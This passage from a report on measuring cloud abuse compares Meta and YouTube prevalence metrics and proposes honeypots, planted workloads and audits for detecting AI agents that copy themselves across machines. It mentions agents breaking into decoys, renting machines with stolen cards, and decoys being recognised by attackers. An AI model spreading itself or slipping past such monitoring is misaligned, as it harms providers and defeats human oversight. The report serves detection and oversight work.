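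Honeypots, decoy machines such as the one that recorded Symantec's attack tool, measure activity outside the provider's customer base. The number of break-ins they record doesn't depend on how many analysts the provider employs. If 100 identical decoys recorded 10 break-ins by copying agents one month and 40 the next, while removals stayed at 200 a week, the provider would have good reason to doubt that the problem was under control. This is the only method here that could reveal growth on machines that no abuse team watches. But a few busy attackers can account for most of the break-ins, experienced attackers may recognise a decoy, and an agent that rents machines with stolen cards doesn't need to break into any.

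### What Meta and YouTube measure

Large social media companies have published prevalence estimates for years, which gives some idea of what cloud providers could expect. Meta samples content, labels the violations, and estimates violating material's share of views. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier. On Instagram it rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta attributes both increases to real-world events. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

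Prevalence can rise while removals fall. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta took down less content overall in early 2025, after it overhauled its moderation policies, while the prevalence of violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. A reader who saw only the removal count could have mistaken the drop for an improvement.

Prevalence estimates depend on how reviewers label the samples. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook.

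In March 2026, Meta also said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. This could create a version of the two-detector problem. If similar models remove the content and label the sample, they will tend to miss the same images, and measured prevalence will fall further than true prevalence. This might explain some of the fall in Facebook's nudity figure, though better enforcement is also a good explanation.

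YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, an estimate of the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules, not counting spam. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube takes a sample of views and sends the videos to reviewers. When YouTube (2021) first published the rate, it was 0.16–0.18%, more than 70% lower than in 2017. The rate changes with the rules as well as with behaviour. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says that a stricter gambling policy raised it slightly in early 2025.

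A percentage can also hide growth in the total. The NZ Herald reported in 2021 that YouTube wouldn't say how many times people had watched the offending videos. Those videos' share of views fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.16–0.18%, but if total views quadrupled over that period, people were still watching them about as often as before.

In a December 2025 court filing, more than two dozen state attorneys general accused Meta of promoting one type of prevalence metric while suppressing an internal survey with conflicting results (MLex, *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments*, 2025). The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, reports plaintiffs' claim that in a 2021 survey, more than 8% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on Instagram in the past week.

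A survey result like that can be true even when prevalence is tiny. If 0.01% of posts show self-harm, a teenager who looks at 1,000 posts a week has almost a 10% chance of seeing at least one. A company that publishes only the prevalence figure therefore gives a misleading impression, even if the figure is correct. A single rate for all users can also hide differences between groups. MLex (2026) reports trial evidence that Instagram's algorithms sent harmful content to teenagers at a much higher rate than to adults. Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $18 billion that August, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*, so the states' accusations remain allegations.

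Cloud providers would also have to choose their unit carefully. Views make sense for a video because the harm comes from people watching it. For anything that copies itself, a cloud provider should count the copies, because if it measured machine time instead, one large cryptocurrency miner could outweigh a thousand small copies of an agent.

### What a provider could publish

The costs below are for the team of ten analysts, with 1.5 hours per investigation.

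| Measure | What it helps to tell apart | Cost | Privacy burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog size and age | A growing queue from a stable one | Very low | None if published as totals |
| Share of alerts never opened | A team out of hours from one that keeps up | Very low | None if published as totals |
| Hit rate of lowest-ranked alerts opened | Many offenders just below the cut-off from few | Very low | None if published as totals |
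| Time from start of activity to removal | Slow discovery from fast | Some extra work on each case | Low, mostly records of confirmed offenders |
| Random sample of 100 unopened alerts | A backlog of offenders from a backlog of false alarms | 150 hours | Moderate |
| Two-week surge | Unexamined offenders from an honest lack of them among alerts | 300 hours | Moderate, more customers investigated |
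| Random audit of 3,000 workloads | Low prevalence from poor detection | 4,500 hours | High, nearly all those investigated are innocent |
| Two detectors | Offenders mostly found from mostly missed | A second detection method | Moderate to high, depending on what it scans |
| 100 planted workloads | Poor detection from too few analysts | Setup, plus about 30 hours | Very low |
| Honeypots | Growth elsewhere from a stable outside threat | Setup and upkeep | Low, though logs may identify owners of hijacked machines |

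A provider could cover a lot of this by publishing four yearly figures next to its removal count: the number of alerts it received, the share still unopened after 30 days, the number of investigations it completed, and the number of planted workloads it removed out of the total it planted. It should also say when it changed its alert threshold or its rules for merging and closing alerts, without giving the thresholds. None of this requires it to look at more customers than it does now.

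Together, these measures would make saturation hard to hide. A provider with 360 removals a quarter, 3% of alerts unopened and 70 of 100 planted workloads removed has a fairly strong case that abuse is under control on its own machines. If 60% of alerts went unopened and it caught only 18 of the 100, the same 360 removals would not be reassuring. The planted workloads are the easiest part to manipulate, because a provider could choose ones it knows its software will catch. An outside auditor should therefore design them.
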